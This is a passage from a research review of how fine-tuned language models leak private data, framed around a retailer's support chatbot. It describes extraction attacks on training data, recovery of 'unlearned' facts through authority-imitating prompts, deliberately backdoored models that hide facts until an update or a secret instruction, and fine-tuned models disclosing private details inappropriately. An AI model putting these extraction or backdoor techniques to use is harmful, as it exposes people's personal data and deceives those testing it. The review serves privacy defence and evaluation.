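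Some addresses didn't appear in the output soon after the model trained on them but did appear later. The researchers call this assisted memorisation, and it accounted for up to a third of the memorised addresses. To check whether these addresses would have surfaced anyway, they repeated the later training seven times for each of four addresses, with different data. On average, the addresses became extractable in only about 36 percent of the runs, so whether they surfaced depended on the later data.

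Text that shared a name with the address seems to have been the main trigger. For 177 addresses that had surfaced late, the researchers removed text with matching names from the data that came just before the addresses surfaced, then repeated that part of the training. Only 10 of the addresses surfaced this time.

That is strong evidence about the cause, but some of the addresses may not have been memorized. The test counted any output that matched an address in the training data. A model trained on more examples of people called John may become more likely to combine "john" with a common surname and domain, and some of those combinations will match real addresses by chance. Checking the outputs against control addresses withheld from training would show how often this happens.

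Borkar and colleagues argue that ordinary fine-tuning could expose personal details from pretraining in the same way. Their experiments don't test this directly, because the model learned and later revealed the addresses within a single round of fine-tuning. The result applies more clearly to a company that, like the retailer, keeps training its model on new tickets. A new customer's ticket could make it easier to extract the address of an earlier customer with the same first name.

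Adding people to the dataset had a similar effect when the researchers trained a new copy from the start. They compared models fine-tuned on 10 to 100 percent of the addresses. Addresses in the smallest set were about 7.5 times as likely to be extracted from the model trained on the full set as from the one trained on that smallest set alone.

Deleting some people's data could expose other people's. The researchers deleted every address they had extracted, fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data and repeated the same prompts, which produced some new addresses. The prompts stopped producing new addresses only after four rounds of deletion. Retraining on unchanged data produced fewer new addresses, so random variation between training runs doesn't explain the effect. The first model had already assigned fairly high probabilities to the newly exposed addresses. A retailer that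 retrains its model to honour one customer's deletion request could therefore expose another customer's address, even if the model's refusals haven't weakened.

### Facts that return after unlearning

Retraining a large model each time someone asks for their data to be deleted takes a lot of computation. Unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen particular data, using less computation than retraining. Most methods adjust the weights, while some only change the prompt. Researchers have recovered supposedly deleted facts with new prompts, different ways of choosing the model's output, and further training.

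*AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Hughes, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study that used reworded questions and strategic prompts, without retraining, to recover information that models had been told to forget. *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成* (何, 2026) reports that researchers from Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested six unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. For the four methods that adjust the weights, adversarial prompts recovered the target facts in 72.8 to 84.3 percent of attempts, compared with 87.5 percent for a model that had not been through unlearning.

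Prompts that claimed authority or imitated system instructions worked best, with an average success rate of 86.6 percent. Multiple-choice questions worked least well, at 45 to 70 percent. In seven languages other than English, the researchers recovered facts in only 33 of 1,116 tests. The model may have learned the facts in a form that was hard to retrieve except in English, so the low rate doesn't necessarily mean unlearning works better in those languages. Checking this would require running the same tests before unlearning.

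Indirect questions can also get around unlearning. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that after unlearning with five common methods, facts were often easier to recover through questions that needed several steps of reasoning than through direct ones. A developer who tests only with direct questions could therefore wrongly conclude that the facts are gone.

An attacker who can see token probabilities may be able to recover forgotten details without a cleverly worded question. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers changed how they selected each output token, focusing on tokens relevant to the detail they wanted. In one test, this recovered 97 percent of the postcodes that the model had apparently forgotten. Unlearning had stopped the model from giving the postcodes in its normal output but had left them visible in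 its probabilities.

Research on models' internals also suggests that seemingly forgotten information can be recovered. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026) describes an Anthropic study of models that had supposedly unlearned cybersecurity knowledge. When the researchers removed the multiple-choice letters and compared the probabilities of the full answers, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. In several models, resetting a few dozen of roughly 460,000 neurons restored some of the missing answers. Some unlearning methods had suppressed the answer only in the layers near the output, similar to what Janus found in GPT-2 after ordinary forgetting.

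Further training can also bring back unlearned facts, but the result depends on what the new data contains. In *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026), researchers fine-tuned unlearned Llama-2 models on the deleted data. Models treated with three common unlearning methods quickly regained the data, while a new method slowed the recovery. Because this training supplied the answers again, it can't show how much the models had kept.

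An earlier experiment by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, which 新智元 also describes, avoided this problem. They fine-tuned models on some of the deleted facts and tested them on others that couldn't be inferred from those. Accuracy returned to 88 percent of its level before unlearning. As in the Janus attack, a sample of the lost information helped recover the rest.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, asked whether harmless data could have the same effect. They deliberately built models to reveal hidden facts after one small update, using a training loss with two main parts:

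L(θ; X⁺, Y⁺) + L(θ − η∇L(θ; B); X⁻, Y⁻)

The first part rewards the model for behaving well with its current weights θ, and the second rewards it for giving the forbidden answers Y⁻ after one training step of size η on harmless data B. For the privacy test, the researchers added a penalty for revealing the facts too early.

The resulting versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B revealed none of the TOFU facts at first. After one update on 32 harmless Alpaca examples, their scores on those facts rose from 0 to 1, the maximum. An update on Dolly had the same effect on the Llama model but raised the Mistral model's score only to 0.175. Training on maths problems recovered none of the facts in either model.

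The researchers also proved that no amount of ordinary questioning can rule out this kind of hidden behaviour. The proof uses the fact that different weights can produce identical answers. For two successive layers with weight matrices W₁ and W₂, any invertible matrix A gives

W₂W₁x = (W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)x

The two versions give the same output for every input x. But training adjusts each matrix separately, so the choice of A affects what the model does after the next update. With enough spare weights, someone can choose A so that a particular update produces a forbidden answer.

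Bakman and colleagues don't claim that this happens often in normal training. Unmodified versions of both models changed little after the same updates, but they had apparently never learned most of the facts about the invented authors, so their stability is weak evidence about ordinary unlearning. The more realistic danger is a supplier that hides information in a model on purpose. A company that needs a model to have forgotten someone would have to test it again after fine-tuning, because a clean result beforehand can't rule out that the information will return.

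## Recovering the private data used for fine-tuning

Only the retailer's fine-tuned model has trained on the retailer's support tickets. Such a model has usually trained on the same few thousand records several times, so it may have memorized them better than most of its pretraining text. But the methods that recover the most data require more access to the model than a chat interface provides.

### Why a small dataset is easy to memorise

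A pretrained model already predicts ordinary English well, so it learns little from most of the words in a ticket. Each token adds −log p to the loss, where p is the probability the model gave it. With natural logarithms, a word given a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1, while a digit of an order number, which the model has only a one in ten chance of guessing, adds about 2.3. Training therefore has the most effect on how the model predicts details that can't be inferred from the rest of the text. If the order number is in the customer's message, the model can learn to copy it. Otherwise, it can reduce the loss much further only by memorizing the number, and each pass over the data is another chance to do so.

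In *Pandora's White-Box*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly this happens. They fine-tuned five models on 1,000 passages of public text that the developers of the Pythia model family had held out of training. They then gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage, collected 20 continuations and used a score to pick one. The table shows how often that pick exactly matched the passage's next 50 tokens.

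| Model | 1 pass | 2 passes | 3 passes | 4 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1B weights | 0% | 1.6% | 53.6% | 79.8% |
| Pythia, 1.4B weights | 0% | 1.6% | 47.2% | 87.4% |
| Pythia, 2.8B weights | 0.8% | 7.8% | 59.2% | 89.8% |
| Llama-7B | 0.6% | 9.8% | 60.2% | 90.2% |
| Llama-7B-chat | 0.4% | 14.4% | 62.2% | 89.2% |

The paper's main claim is that an attacker can extract over half of a fine-tuning set after three passes of training, and this holds for four of the five models. The share extracted jumps between the second and third passes, which is striking because three passes is an ordinary amount of fine-tuning. When the jump occurs probably depends on the learning rate, which was ten times the rate Furukawa and Oprea used for their medical and legal conversations.

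Records repeated in the fine-tuning data are even easier to recover. In *Forget to Flourish*, Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-2 on Wikipedia text mixed with records containing personal details. Given the first fifth of each of 500 records, the model completed 32 when each record appeared once, 245 when each appeared five times and 430 when each appeared fifteen times. They had tampered with the model before fine-tuning it to make it leak more, so an ordinary model would probably complete fewer.

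Furukawa and Oprea found no consistent link between repetition and recovery. Their invented customers appeared in about 2.6 conversations on average, always fewer than ten, and each conversation was different. An attacker also had to match the detail to the right person. A customer who writes to the retailer three times about different orders is closer to these invented customers than to a record copied fifteen times.

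Larger models tend to memorise more. In one of Furukawa and Oprea's tests, the attacker had a short summary of a person's symptoms and five guesses at their email address. Fine-tuning lowered the success rate by 0.6 percentage points in a model with 3 billion weights, but raised it by 4.8 points in one with 7 billion and by 13.8 points in one with 14 billion. Size isn't the only factor, since a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights showed only small gains after the same training.

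The evidence on LoRA is mixed. Rashid and colleagues recovered 93 of 500 news abstracts and 8 of 500 personal records from an untampered Llama-2 after full fine-tuning, but only 6 abstracts and no records after LoRA. The LoRA models predicted unseen text almost as well, so they hadn't failed to learn. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), however, found in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* that LoRA made little difference. The backdoor in their models, a hidden behaviour triggered by a secret instruction, may have made up for weaker memorisation. Marinelli and Eckhoff also recovered 37 passwords despite LoRA, after 200 training passes. LoRA seems to reduce memorisation at moderate settings, but a company can't rely on it to protect private data.

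A less visible setting, which parts of the conversation the loss is computed on, can matter more. Some fine-tuning software includes the customer's messages, and Zhang and colleagues report that this was the default in TRL, a popular open-source library. In their tests, the average overlap between the model's output and real user messages from the fine-tuning data was 29.8 percent with loss on the whole conversation and 5.2 percent with loss on the replies alone. The retailer can therefore reduce the risk by computing the loss only on its agents' replies.

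### Asking about a named person

Most of these tests start with part of the record, but an attacker is more likely to start with a name. Furukawa and Oprea designed their study around that situation.

The researchers took real medical and legal questions from Reddit and had a language model extend each one into a conversation. In the added turns, the user asks for help that requires personal details, such as finding a nearby clinic, writing to a doctor or drafting a court filing. The researchers invented a profile for each user that matched the age, sex and medical history in the original post. They made sure the personal details appeared in the assistant's replies, because the training loss was computed only on those replies. They then fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a pretrained model without chat training, and kept the version from after five passes through the data because it had the lowest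 loss on held-out conversations.

The attacker always knows the target's name, and in some tests nothing else. In others they also have demographic details, a few keywords about the person's problem, or a summary of one or two sentences. The best-informed attacker has the text of the training reply up to the missing detail, with other personal data removed. Another knows only the name and the kind of conversations the company trained on, and adds invented details to the request, such as a headache.

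The attack gives the model an unfinished sentence and searches for the most probable way to complete it with a city, email address or date of birth. Ordinary search methods drop answers that begin with an unlikely token. For example, "12/1" may be more probable than "12/3" even when "12/31" is the most probable full date. Furukawa and Oprea's method, COVA, keeps hundreds of partial answers during the search so that it can still find a probable answer that begins with an unlikely token.

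To separate remembered details from common guesses, the researchers score each complete answer C as

s(C) = ℓ(C | P_t) − ℓ(C | P_g)

where ℓ is the summed log-probability introduced earlier, P_t is an opening that names the target, and P_g is a neutral one that mentions only the type of detail. The score measures how much more probable the answer becomes when the model sees the person's name. Suppose Chicago scores −3 after both openings. Its difference is 0, so the name made no difference and Chicago is just a common guess. If Boise scores −6 after the name and −9 after the neutral opening, its difference is 3, and the name made it about 20 times as probable. Boise then ranks above Chicago, even though the model considers Chicago the likelier answer. The attacker can do all of this with the fine-tuned model alone.

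The researchers used this comparison only to reorder the top 10 cities and the top 20 dates. Reordering them can't change whether the right answer is among the first 25 or 50 guesses, so COVA's advantage there comes from the wider search. The researchers didn't use the comparison for email addresses, because these depend so much on the name that a neutral opening gives no useful baseline. Given only a name, COVA found 15.9 percent of the medical users' email addresses within 50 guesses, compared with 10.1 percent for beam search, a standard method, and 4.0 percent for random sampling.

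The table gives the share of details that COVA recovered within 50 guesses before and after fine-tuning.

| Detail | Medical, name only | Medical, redacted record | Legal, name only |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 11.1% → 15.7% | 8.0% → 22.6% | 30.4% → 36.0% |
| Email address | 7.9% → 15.9% | 9.0% → 20.8% | 6.1% → 14.9% |
| Date of birth | 0% → 0.2% | 0% → 2.6% | 0.2% → 0.4% |

Fine-tuning roughly doubled the recovery of email addresses within fifty guesses, which is a generous limit. With five guesses and only a name, the rate for medical users rose from 2.5 to 4.6 percent. Dates of birth are the hardest of the three to guess and were also the hardest to recover. The rate for legal users' cities was high before fine-tuning because many of these users lived in the same places. The researchers had already excluded New York and Los Angeles, which the original model guessed for almost everyone.

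Knowing more about the target often made little difference. The attacker who padded the request with an invented headache recovered 22.3 percent of the medical users' cities and 21.1 percent of their email addresses, about as many as the attacker with the redacted record did. In the legal data, the attacker with only a name recovered slightly more email addresses than the one with the redacted record. Much of the benefit of extra knowledge seems to come from imitating the training data, which an outsider can do without knowing much about the person. Dates of birth were an exception, since the attacker who used the invented headache recovered only 0.2 percent of them.

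Prompts that copy the format of a different dataset can reduce the amount of private data recovered. When Furukawa and Oprea added eight public pairs of names and email addresses to the prompt, recovery of medical users' addresses fell from 15.9 to 8.0 percent. Example pairs had helped recover addresses from the GPT-2 models that Chen and colleagues trained on Enron addresses, probably because the examples revealed the company's naming pattern.

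Furukawa and Oprea attribute the rise after fine-tuning to memorisation, but some of it could come from better guessing. Fine-tuning also teaches a model what the addresses in this dataset look like and which cities are common. It may also teach the model to work out a birth year from an age. When the attacker knew the person's age and other demographic details, recovery of medical users' birth dates rose from 0 to 1.5 percent. The researchers added random digits and letters to many of the email addresses, which makes lucky guesses less likely, though the original model still found some. Testing the attack on invented people withheld from training would have shown how much guessing improved.

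The researchers also fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and attacked it using only names. Within five guesses, recovery rose from 0.7 to 2.6 percent for cities and from 3.2 to 4.6 percent for email addresses. Within 50 guesses, it rose from 2.9 to 8.1 percent for cities and from 5.5 to 13.2 percent for email addresses. The attack had to omit the likelihood comparison because Google's interface returned probabilities for only the 20 most likely next tokens and couldn't score a chosen answer after a different opening. The increase was still similar to Qwen's, which suggests that a closed commercial model offers little protection if customers can see token probabilities.

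### Recovering passages and training examples

Some attackers want the records themselves. In the experiments with 1,000 public passages, Wang and colleagues chose among the 20 continuations by comparing the fine-tuned model's loss on each with the original model's. If the fine-tuned model's loss was much lower, the continuation was probably in the fine-tuning data. The attacker needs loss values from both models, which is realistic if the company started from an open-weight model and the company's interface returns token probabilities.

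An attacker without those values might still recover the data. After four passes, the models gave about 91 percent of the correct continuations a probability above one in ten. Such a continuation would appear at least twice in 20 attempts on average, and the repetition would suggest that it was correct. The attacker might not need a long excerpt. When given only the first two tokens of a passage, Llama-7B after two passes assigned the correct next 25 tokens a probability above one in ten for nearly 30 percent of the passages. If the first two tokens were a patient's name, the model could continue with text from the patient's medical record.

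Recovering the answers in instruction data is harder. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* fine-tuned Llama-2 on instructions and answers, then gave it 10,000 of the same instructions. None of its replies matched the training answer exactly. Given the correct answer up to some point, the model predicted the next token correctly 83 percent of the time. The paper concludes that the model had retained the data, but that one different word early in a reply made the rest diverge from the training answer. Some of that accuracy must come from general language ability, since any good language model predicts many words correctly in text it has never seen.

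The method finds places where the fine-tuned model had low confidence, substitutes the second most likely token, and generates a new ending from there. It then compares these alternatives with the output of an untuned model. It keeps two answers, the one closest to that output and the one least similar to the fine-tuned model's remaining alternatives. The attacker needs token probabilities and at least part of the instruction or the answer.

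When the attacker knew the full instruction, similarity to the training answers rose modestly. The BLEU score, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1, went from 0.651 to 0.676 for code and from 0.390 to 0.445 for maths. These scores don't prove that the model memorised the answers, because two correct solutions to the same maths problem will share some wording. The results matter more to a company worried about a competitor copying its training data than to a customer worried about their address. The repetitive-word attack that had worked on ChatGPT recovered nothing here that passed a manual check.

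Even if a company fine-tunes on machine-written records to avoid the problem, its model may reveal more private data from pretraining. In *Generated Data with Fake Privacy*, Akkus, Poorghaffar Aghdam and colleagues (2024) had one Pythia model write emails in the style of the Enron archive, which was in its pretraining data, and fine-tuned smaller Pythia models on them. They asked the smaller models for the addresses of 1,000 people in the archive. After fine-tuning, the number of answers that closely matched the real address rose from 36 to 52 in the smallest model, from 41 to 53 in the next and from 48 to 58 in the largest.

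These were mainly addresses from the archive, so the experiment is more a test of whether synthetic records expose pretraining data than of whether they protect a company's own data. It is flawed even for that purpose, because the researchers gave the generator the openings of 2,220 real emails to continue and drew the test names from the first 1,000 of them. Synthetic data can carry real details that the generator has seen, so some of the real addresses may have been in the fine-tuning text. In related tests, extraction with some prompt formats rose by about 40 percent even when the models had no matching email data in their pretraining. Better guessing, or details in the new text, must explain at least part of that increase.

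### Starting models built to leak

In the attacks described so far, the company starts with a model that nobody has tampered with. But anyone can publish an open-weight model, and a malicious publisher can design one to leak the data a later user trains it on.

Zhang and colleagues tested an attack in which a model's publisher hides a backdoor in it before release. A company downloads the model, fine-tunes it on private data and offers it as a chatbot. The publisher then uses a secret instruction to make the chatbot repeat user messages from the fine-tuning data. The publisher needs only the text of the chatbot's replies and has no access to the company's training process. The backdoor didn't reduce performance on standard tests, so the company would have little reason to suspect it.

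With no knowledge of the dataset, the researchers recovered at best 76.3 percent of 5,000 user messages word for word, using words that commonly begin messages in public data. When they knew the real opening words and how many messages began with each, the figure rose to 94.9 percent. The attack is conspicuous because they collected 2,000 replies for each opening word they tried, or as many as 100,000 for fifty words. A company that limits or monitors use of its chatbot has a good chance of noticing it.

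Rashid and colleagues studied a publisher who makes a model more likely to memorise the data a company later fine-tunes it on. In their test, the publisher already knows the first fifth of each private record and tries to recover the rest. Tampering raised the number of personal records recovered from fully fine-tuned Llama-2 from 8 to 32 out of 500. In GPT-Neo, a smaller model, the number rose from 42 to 103. When Llama-2 was fine-tuned with LoRA instead, the number rose only from 0 to 5. This attack is weaker than the backdoor and requires much more prior knowledge, but it doesn't need a secret instruction to trigger it.

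### What an outsider could recover through chat

The retailer's outsider can send messages and read the replies. Most of the attacks assume more than that.

| Study | Data recovered | What the attacker needs | Chat alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furukawa and Oprea | Details of a named person | Token probabilities | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Rest of a passage | Its opening, and loss values from two models | Not as tested |
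| *Differentiation-Based Extraction* | Training answers or instructions | Part of the example, and token probabilities | No |
| Akkus and colleagues | Mainly addresses from pretraining | Text output and example pairs | Possibly |
| Zhang and colleagues | User messages | A backdoored starting model | Yes |
| Rashid and colleagues | Rest of a record | A tampered starting model and part of the record | Possibly |

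"Possibly" means that the attacker needs only text output but the researchers tested the model without a chat format. Rashid and colleagues also controlled how the model searched for its output, which a chat user can't do.

Two control experiments are closer to the retailer's situation. In the first, Zhang and colleagues sent their extraction request to a fine-tuned model without the backdoor and recovered less than 10 percent of the user messages. That model had been trained with loss on the messages, which made memorisation more likely. The dataset was also public, so some matches may have come from pretraining. In the second, the 10,000 direct instructions produced no exact copies of the training answers, but an exact-match test would miss leaks of short details within those answers.

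The measured risk through chat is therefore fairly low, though not zero, for a company that starts from a trustworthy model and hides token probabilities. These tests asked for whole messages or answers, whereas a determined attacker might want only one customer's phone number and could try many different approaches.

### Whether guardrails protect the fine-tuning data

Direct evidence on this question is scarce. In the closest experiment, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of each backdoored model on the 5,000 private examples alone, and another on the same examples plus safety training data consisting of 1,000 adversarial prompts paired with refusals.

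| Model | Safety examples | Harmful requests answered | Average overlap with private messages | Extraction requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 82% | 29.8% | 6.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 32% | 33.9% | 7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 74% | 43.3% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 29% | 39.8% | 11.9% |

The safety examples made both models much less likely to answer harmful requests but hardly affected extraction. Llama did refuse more of the extraction requests, so the researchers asked for 30 replies and kept 10 that weren't refusals, which raised the average overlap to 44.9 percent, slightly above the figure without safety training.

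This shows that a model's attack success rate can be a poor guide to how well it protects its fine-tuning data. It doesn't show that refusals are useless. The backdoor had trained the models to obey one instruction, and there is no sign that the safety examples, which covered harmful requests in general, taught them to withhold training data. The private examples were also ordinary instructions, many of which gave a model no obvious reason to protect them.

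Two other studies compared fine-tuning models with and without chat training. Wang and colleagues extracted 60.2 percent of the test passages from Llama-7B after three passes and 62.2 percent from Llama-7B-chat. Furukawa and Oprea repeated their medical test on the aligned version of Qwen2.5-7B. With only a name and 25 guesses, recovery of email addresses rose by 8.3 percentage points after fine-tuning the aligned version and 7.5 points after fine-tuning the pretrained version. With the redacted record, the rises were 14.4 and 14.8 points, respectively.

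An aligned model can evidently still memorise new records during fine-tuning. But neither test gave the model much chance to refuse. Wang and colleagues asked it to continue a passage of public text, while Furukawa and Oprea read the probabilities of possible answers, which an attacker can do even if the model's most likely reply is a refusal. In the terms used earlier, these experiments mostly measure m, the share of records the model can reproduce, whereas guardrails mainly affect d, the share it discloses when asked.

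None of these studies fine-tuned copies of a model on the same customer records, varied how strongly each copy refused, and then asked each one for those customers' details through an ordinary chat window. Guardrails probably matter most in a chat window, because an outsider there can't see the probabilities behind a refusal and may have no other way to reach the records.

The content of the company's data could also affect those refusals directly. In Furukawa and Oprea's dataset, the assistant routinely writes out people's birth dates and phone numbers because the user asked for help with an email or a form. Training on such replies may teach a model to supply personal details, even if it still refuses to explain how to build a weapon. A retailer's tickets could have the opposite effect if they show agents asking for proof of identity before discussing an order.

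## Disclosing private information held in prompts, memory and documents

A chatbot can disclose private information that it never memorised but received while in use, such as the customer's address that the retailer's chatbot receives whenever it looks up an order. In the formula L = N × m × d, the share of records that the model can reproduce (m) is close to 1 for anything in its input, because language models easily copy text from a prompt. Leakage therefore depends almost entirely on d, the share that the model discloses. A rise in leakage after fine-tuning can't come from new memorisation or better recall of old text, so its cause is easier to identify than in tests on training data.

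It is harder to decide what counts as a leak when private data is in a prompt, memory or document than when it is in the training data. If a model recites a stranger's phone number from its training data, researchers can count that as a leak regardless of who asked. A retailer, however, gives customers' addresses to its chatbot so that the chatbot can use them. Its job includes telling a customer where a parcel is going, but giving that address to the customer's former partner could be dangerous, so the model has to distinguish between the two requests.

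### Privacy as appropriate sharing

Most tests of this judgement draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, information stays private when it moves only in ways that the norms of the setting allow, so it can be shared without a loss of privacy. A doctor can share a patient's depression diagnosis with a specialist, for example, but not with the patient's employer. Changing any one of five elements can turn an acceptable disclosure into a violation: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared, such as in confidence.

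In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) tested whether fine-tuning damages a model's grasp of these norms. One of their two benchmarks, PrivacyLens, has 493 scenarios in which an assistant has already read someone's emails, calendar or notes to carry out a task. In one scenario, a bank manager asks for insights on savings growth to send to his son for a school project, and the manager's notes include a customer's large balance. The model must answer yes or no to whether including the balance in the message would be acceptable.

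In the other benchmark, CIMemories, the model receives about a hundred stored facts about an invented user and writes a message for a particular purpose. A loan application, for example, should mention the user's income but not their medical history. Another language model then checks the message for details that don't belong there. Both benchmarks use ordinary requests, with no attempt to trick the model.

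The paper defines privacy collapse as a rise in inappropriate disclosure after fine-tuning,

E[P_ft(L = 1 | C) − P_base(L = 1 | C)] > τ

while scores on standard tests of ability and safety stay nearly the same. Here C is a context containing sensitive information, L = 1 means that the model discloses it inappropriately, and the subscripts refer to the fine-tuned and original models. The threshold τ can be any number above zero, so the definition covers small rises as well as near-total failures.

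### Teaching a model to use everything it can see

For the main experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write two answers to each of 3,000 office-assistant requests. The "control" answers stay within the request and ask permission before using any other information. The "helpful" answers use whatever information is available without asking. In one example, a user asks about their last appointment. Both answers give the doctor's name and the time, but the helpful one also mentions the user's discussion of back pain and some articles found on the subject.

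Goel and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of each of six models, one on the helpful answers and the other on the control answers. The table shows their accuracy on PrivacyLens.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After control data | After helpful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.33% | 79.25% | 11.85% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.18% | 82.59% | 1.56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91.08% | 91.08% | 5.59% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.54% | 82.01% | 50.51% |
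| Llama-3-8B | 72.36% | 62.04% | 24.64% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.48% | 65.77% | 39.58% |

After training on the helpful data, GPT-4.1 approved the disclosure in about 94 percent of scenarios. The paper describes the lowest scores as near random, but random answers to a yes-or-no question would be right about half the time. The model may have lost its judgement about privacy, or learned to answer yes to anything that resembled using available information. The scoring treats withholding as the right answer, so it can't distinguish these two explanations. Adding scenarios in which sharing was appropriate would have helped to distinguish them.

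The effect was much smaller when the models had to write a message. Accuracy on CIMemories fell by an average of 15 percent of its original value, compared with 70 percent on PrivacyLens. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, but a model that approves a disclosure when asked about it may still leave the information out of a message it writes.

The disclosures on CIMemories were often fairly subtle. About three quarters of GPT-4.1's disclosures involved stored personal details that the task didn't need, most often a home address. The rest were medical or legal details sent to someone who had a reason to receive the message but not those details. For example, a nurse asked for a message to the team lead requesting reassignment from a project. The original model mentioned changes in the nurse's work schedule, while the fine-tuned model disclosed problems with the nurse's licence.

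The paper's main text describes the control models' loss as negligible, at under 1.5 percent, but the appendix figures in the table show drops of 10 to 16 percentage points in three of the six models. GPT-4o's control copy, which was trained on cautious answers, fell from 95.33 to 79.25 percent, about a fifth of the drop that followed training on the helpful data. Fine-tuning itself therefore seems to have done some damage, though the helpful data did much more, leaving GPT-4o 67 points below the control copy.

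Goel and colleagues describe the helpful data as free of explicit privacy violations, but they prompted GPT-4o-mini to write answers that cross contextual boundaries while appearing efficient or personal, and to describe the norm that each answer violated. The largest losses therefore came from data written to ignore boundaries. A company could produce similar data by accident if it wanted an assistant that acts without asking, but most fine-tuning datasets are different.

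### Empathy, customer support and maths

The experiments with existing datasets are closer to normal business use. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 examples from each dataset. The table shows the change in PrivacyLens accuracy as a percentage of its original value.

| Training data | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional conversations | −24.3% | −20.4% |
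| Emotional conversations plus users' demographic details | −33.3% | −22.1% |
| Emotional conversations plus demographic and financial details | −28.5% | −24.2% |
| Customer support conversations | −17.1% | −18.9% |
| Code with added debugging messages | −20.2% | −18.8% |

Maths problems lowered accuracy by only 1.7 percent. They had also done little to weaken refusals in most of the 138 harmless fine-tunes described earlier.

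The customer support result matters most to the retailer. GPT-4.1-mini's approval rate for inappropriate disclosures rose from about 4 percent to about 23 percent, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 16 to 30 percent. The support conversations did not need to contain privacy violations for this to happen. They were public exchanges in which companies tried to resolve complaints, and in one of them the agent even warned the customer not to post account details.

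The content of the support data may not have caused the whole drop. GPT-4.1-mini also lost 14 percent of its accuracy after training on the cautious control answers, so most of its 18.9 percent loss might have come from fine-tuning on any assistant conversations. GPT-4o-mini lost only 2 percent after training on the control data, so the support conversations are a more likely cause of its drop.

Other features of the data may also matter, though the evidence is only suggestive. Adding demographic details to the emotional conversations made GPT-4o-mini worse at protecting private information, but adding financial details as well made it slightly better again. The debugging messages print the values of a program's internal variables, and Goel and colleagues suggest that a model trained on them may learn to treat private information as equally open. The paper reports no result for the same code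 without those messages, so ordinary code might have had a similar effect.

Even 256 demonstrations of the helpful style in the model's prompt had no significant effect. In the tests on Llama-2, by contrast, examples of disclosure in the prompt led chat models to disclose more. Those examples were a much more direct cue, because they showed someone answering requests for personal details.

### Losing privacy judgement while still refusing harm

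The researchers also gave the models trained on emotional and support conversations a test of malicious tasks (AgentHarm) and a test of common-sense questions. Safety scores changed by at most 2 percent, and common-sense scores stayed stable or improved. A company that checked only whether its fine-tuned chatbot still refused harmful requests would have found almost nothing wrong.

A model's privacy judgement can weaken while its other refusals remain intact. This is a different problem from the loss of refusals measured by attack success rates, and fixing one may not fix the other. For instance, the repair by Chhabra and colleagues pushes a model towards refusal mainly when a prompt looks harmful. A request to write to a team lead doesn't look harmful, and the model should write the message without the private details rather than refuse.

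The failure can also happen without an attacker. An honest customer could receive someone else's information, or an employee could send it to the wrong person without noticing. Adversarial prompts might extract more, but Goel and colleagues didn't test them. They report the safety check only for the models with moderate privacy losses, so it is unknown whether GPT-4.1 still refused malicious tasks after its accuracy fell to 5.59 percent.

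### Where the change appears inside the model

To see where the judgement changed, the researchers looked inside Llama-3-8B before and after training on the helpful data. They converted the activity at each layer into probabilities for the final answer, as if the model had stopped there, and calculated

D_ℓ = P_ℓ(withhold) − P_ℓ(share)

where ℓ is the layer. Averaged over 50 scenarios, the original model's score was uncertain in the early layers and moved strongly towards withholding near the output. The fine-tuned model's score stayed near zero through most of the network and ended up favouring disclosure.

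They also calculated, at each layer, the difference between the model's average activity for privacy-preserving responses and for leaky ones. They then measured the cosine similarity between this difference before and after fine-tuning, which is 1 if the direction is unchanged and −1 if it has reversed. The similarity stayed close to 1 at every layer for common-sense questions, but for privacy it fell sharply in layers 25 to 30 and reached −0.75 in the last layer.

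This resembles the earlier finding that fine-tuned models still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones but lose much of the distinction just before they start to answer. However, the reversal in the last layer is partly the same result measured again, because a model that now gives the opposite answer is likely to show opposite activity where it produces that answer. The analysis doesn't show that restoring the original direction would restore the judgement. It also covers only one small model, which was trained for ten passes over the data, while the OpenAI models were trained for one.

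Goel and colleagues used the same measurements to score individual training examples by how far they pushed the model away from withholding private information. The lowest-scoring examples were personal conversations in which the user described feelings or experiences and the assistant responded sympathetically. A customer complaining about repeated misdeliveries scored −4.1, while a customer with a display problem on a watch scored −0.7. If this pattern holds more widely, the retailer's angriest and most personal tickets would do more damage than its technical ones. When the researchers left out the lowest-scoring tenth of the examples, the model lost less of its tendency to withhold private information.

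### Models trained on drunk messages

Shetty, Joshi and Kanhere of the University of New South Wales tested refusals and contextual privacy in the same models in *In Vino Veritas and Vulnerabilities* (2026). They collected about 57,000 training messages from a website of late-night texts and a Reddit forum about drinking, reasoning that drunk people overshare and that a model trained to write like them might too. They fine-tuned four models on the messages, and also tried reinforcement learning and telling a model to act drunk.

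The refusal test used 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark. The privacy test used ConfAIde, which gives the model a short story containing a secret and a question about what the characters should say. The control error is the share of cases in which the model wrongly treats revealing the secret as acceptable. The leakage rate is the share in which its response reveals the secret.

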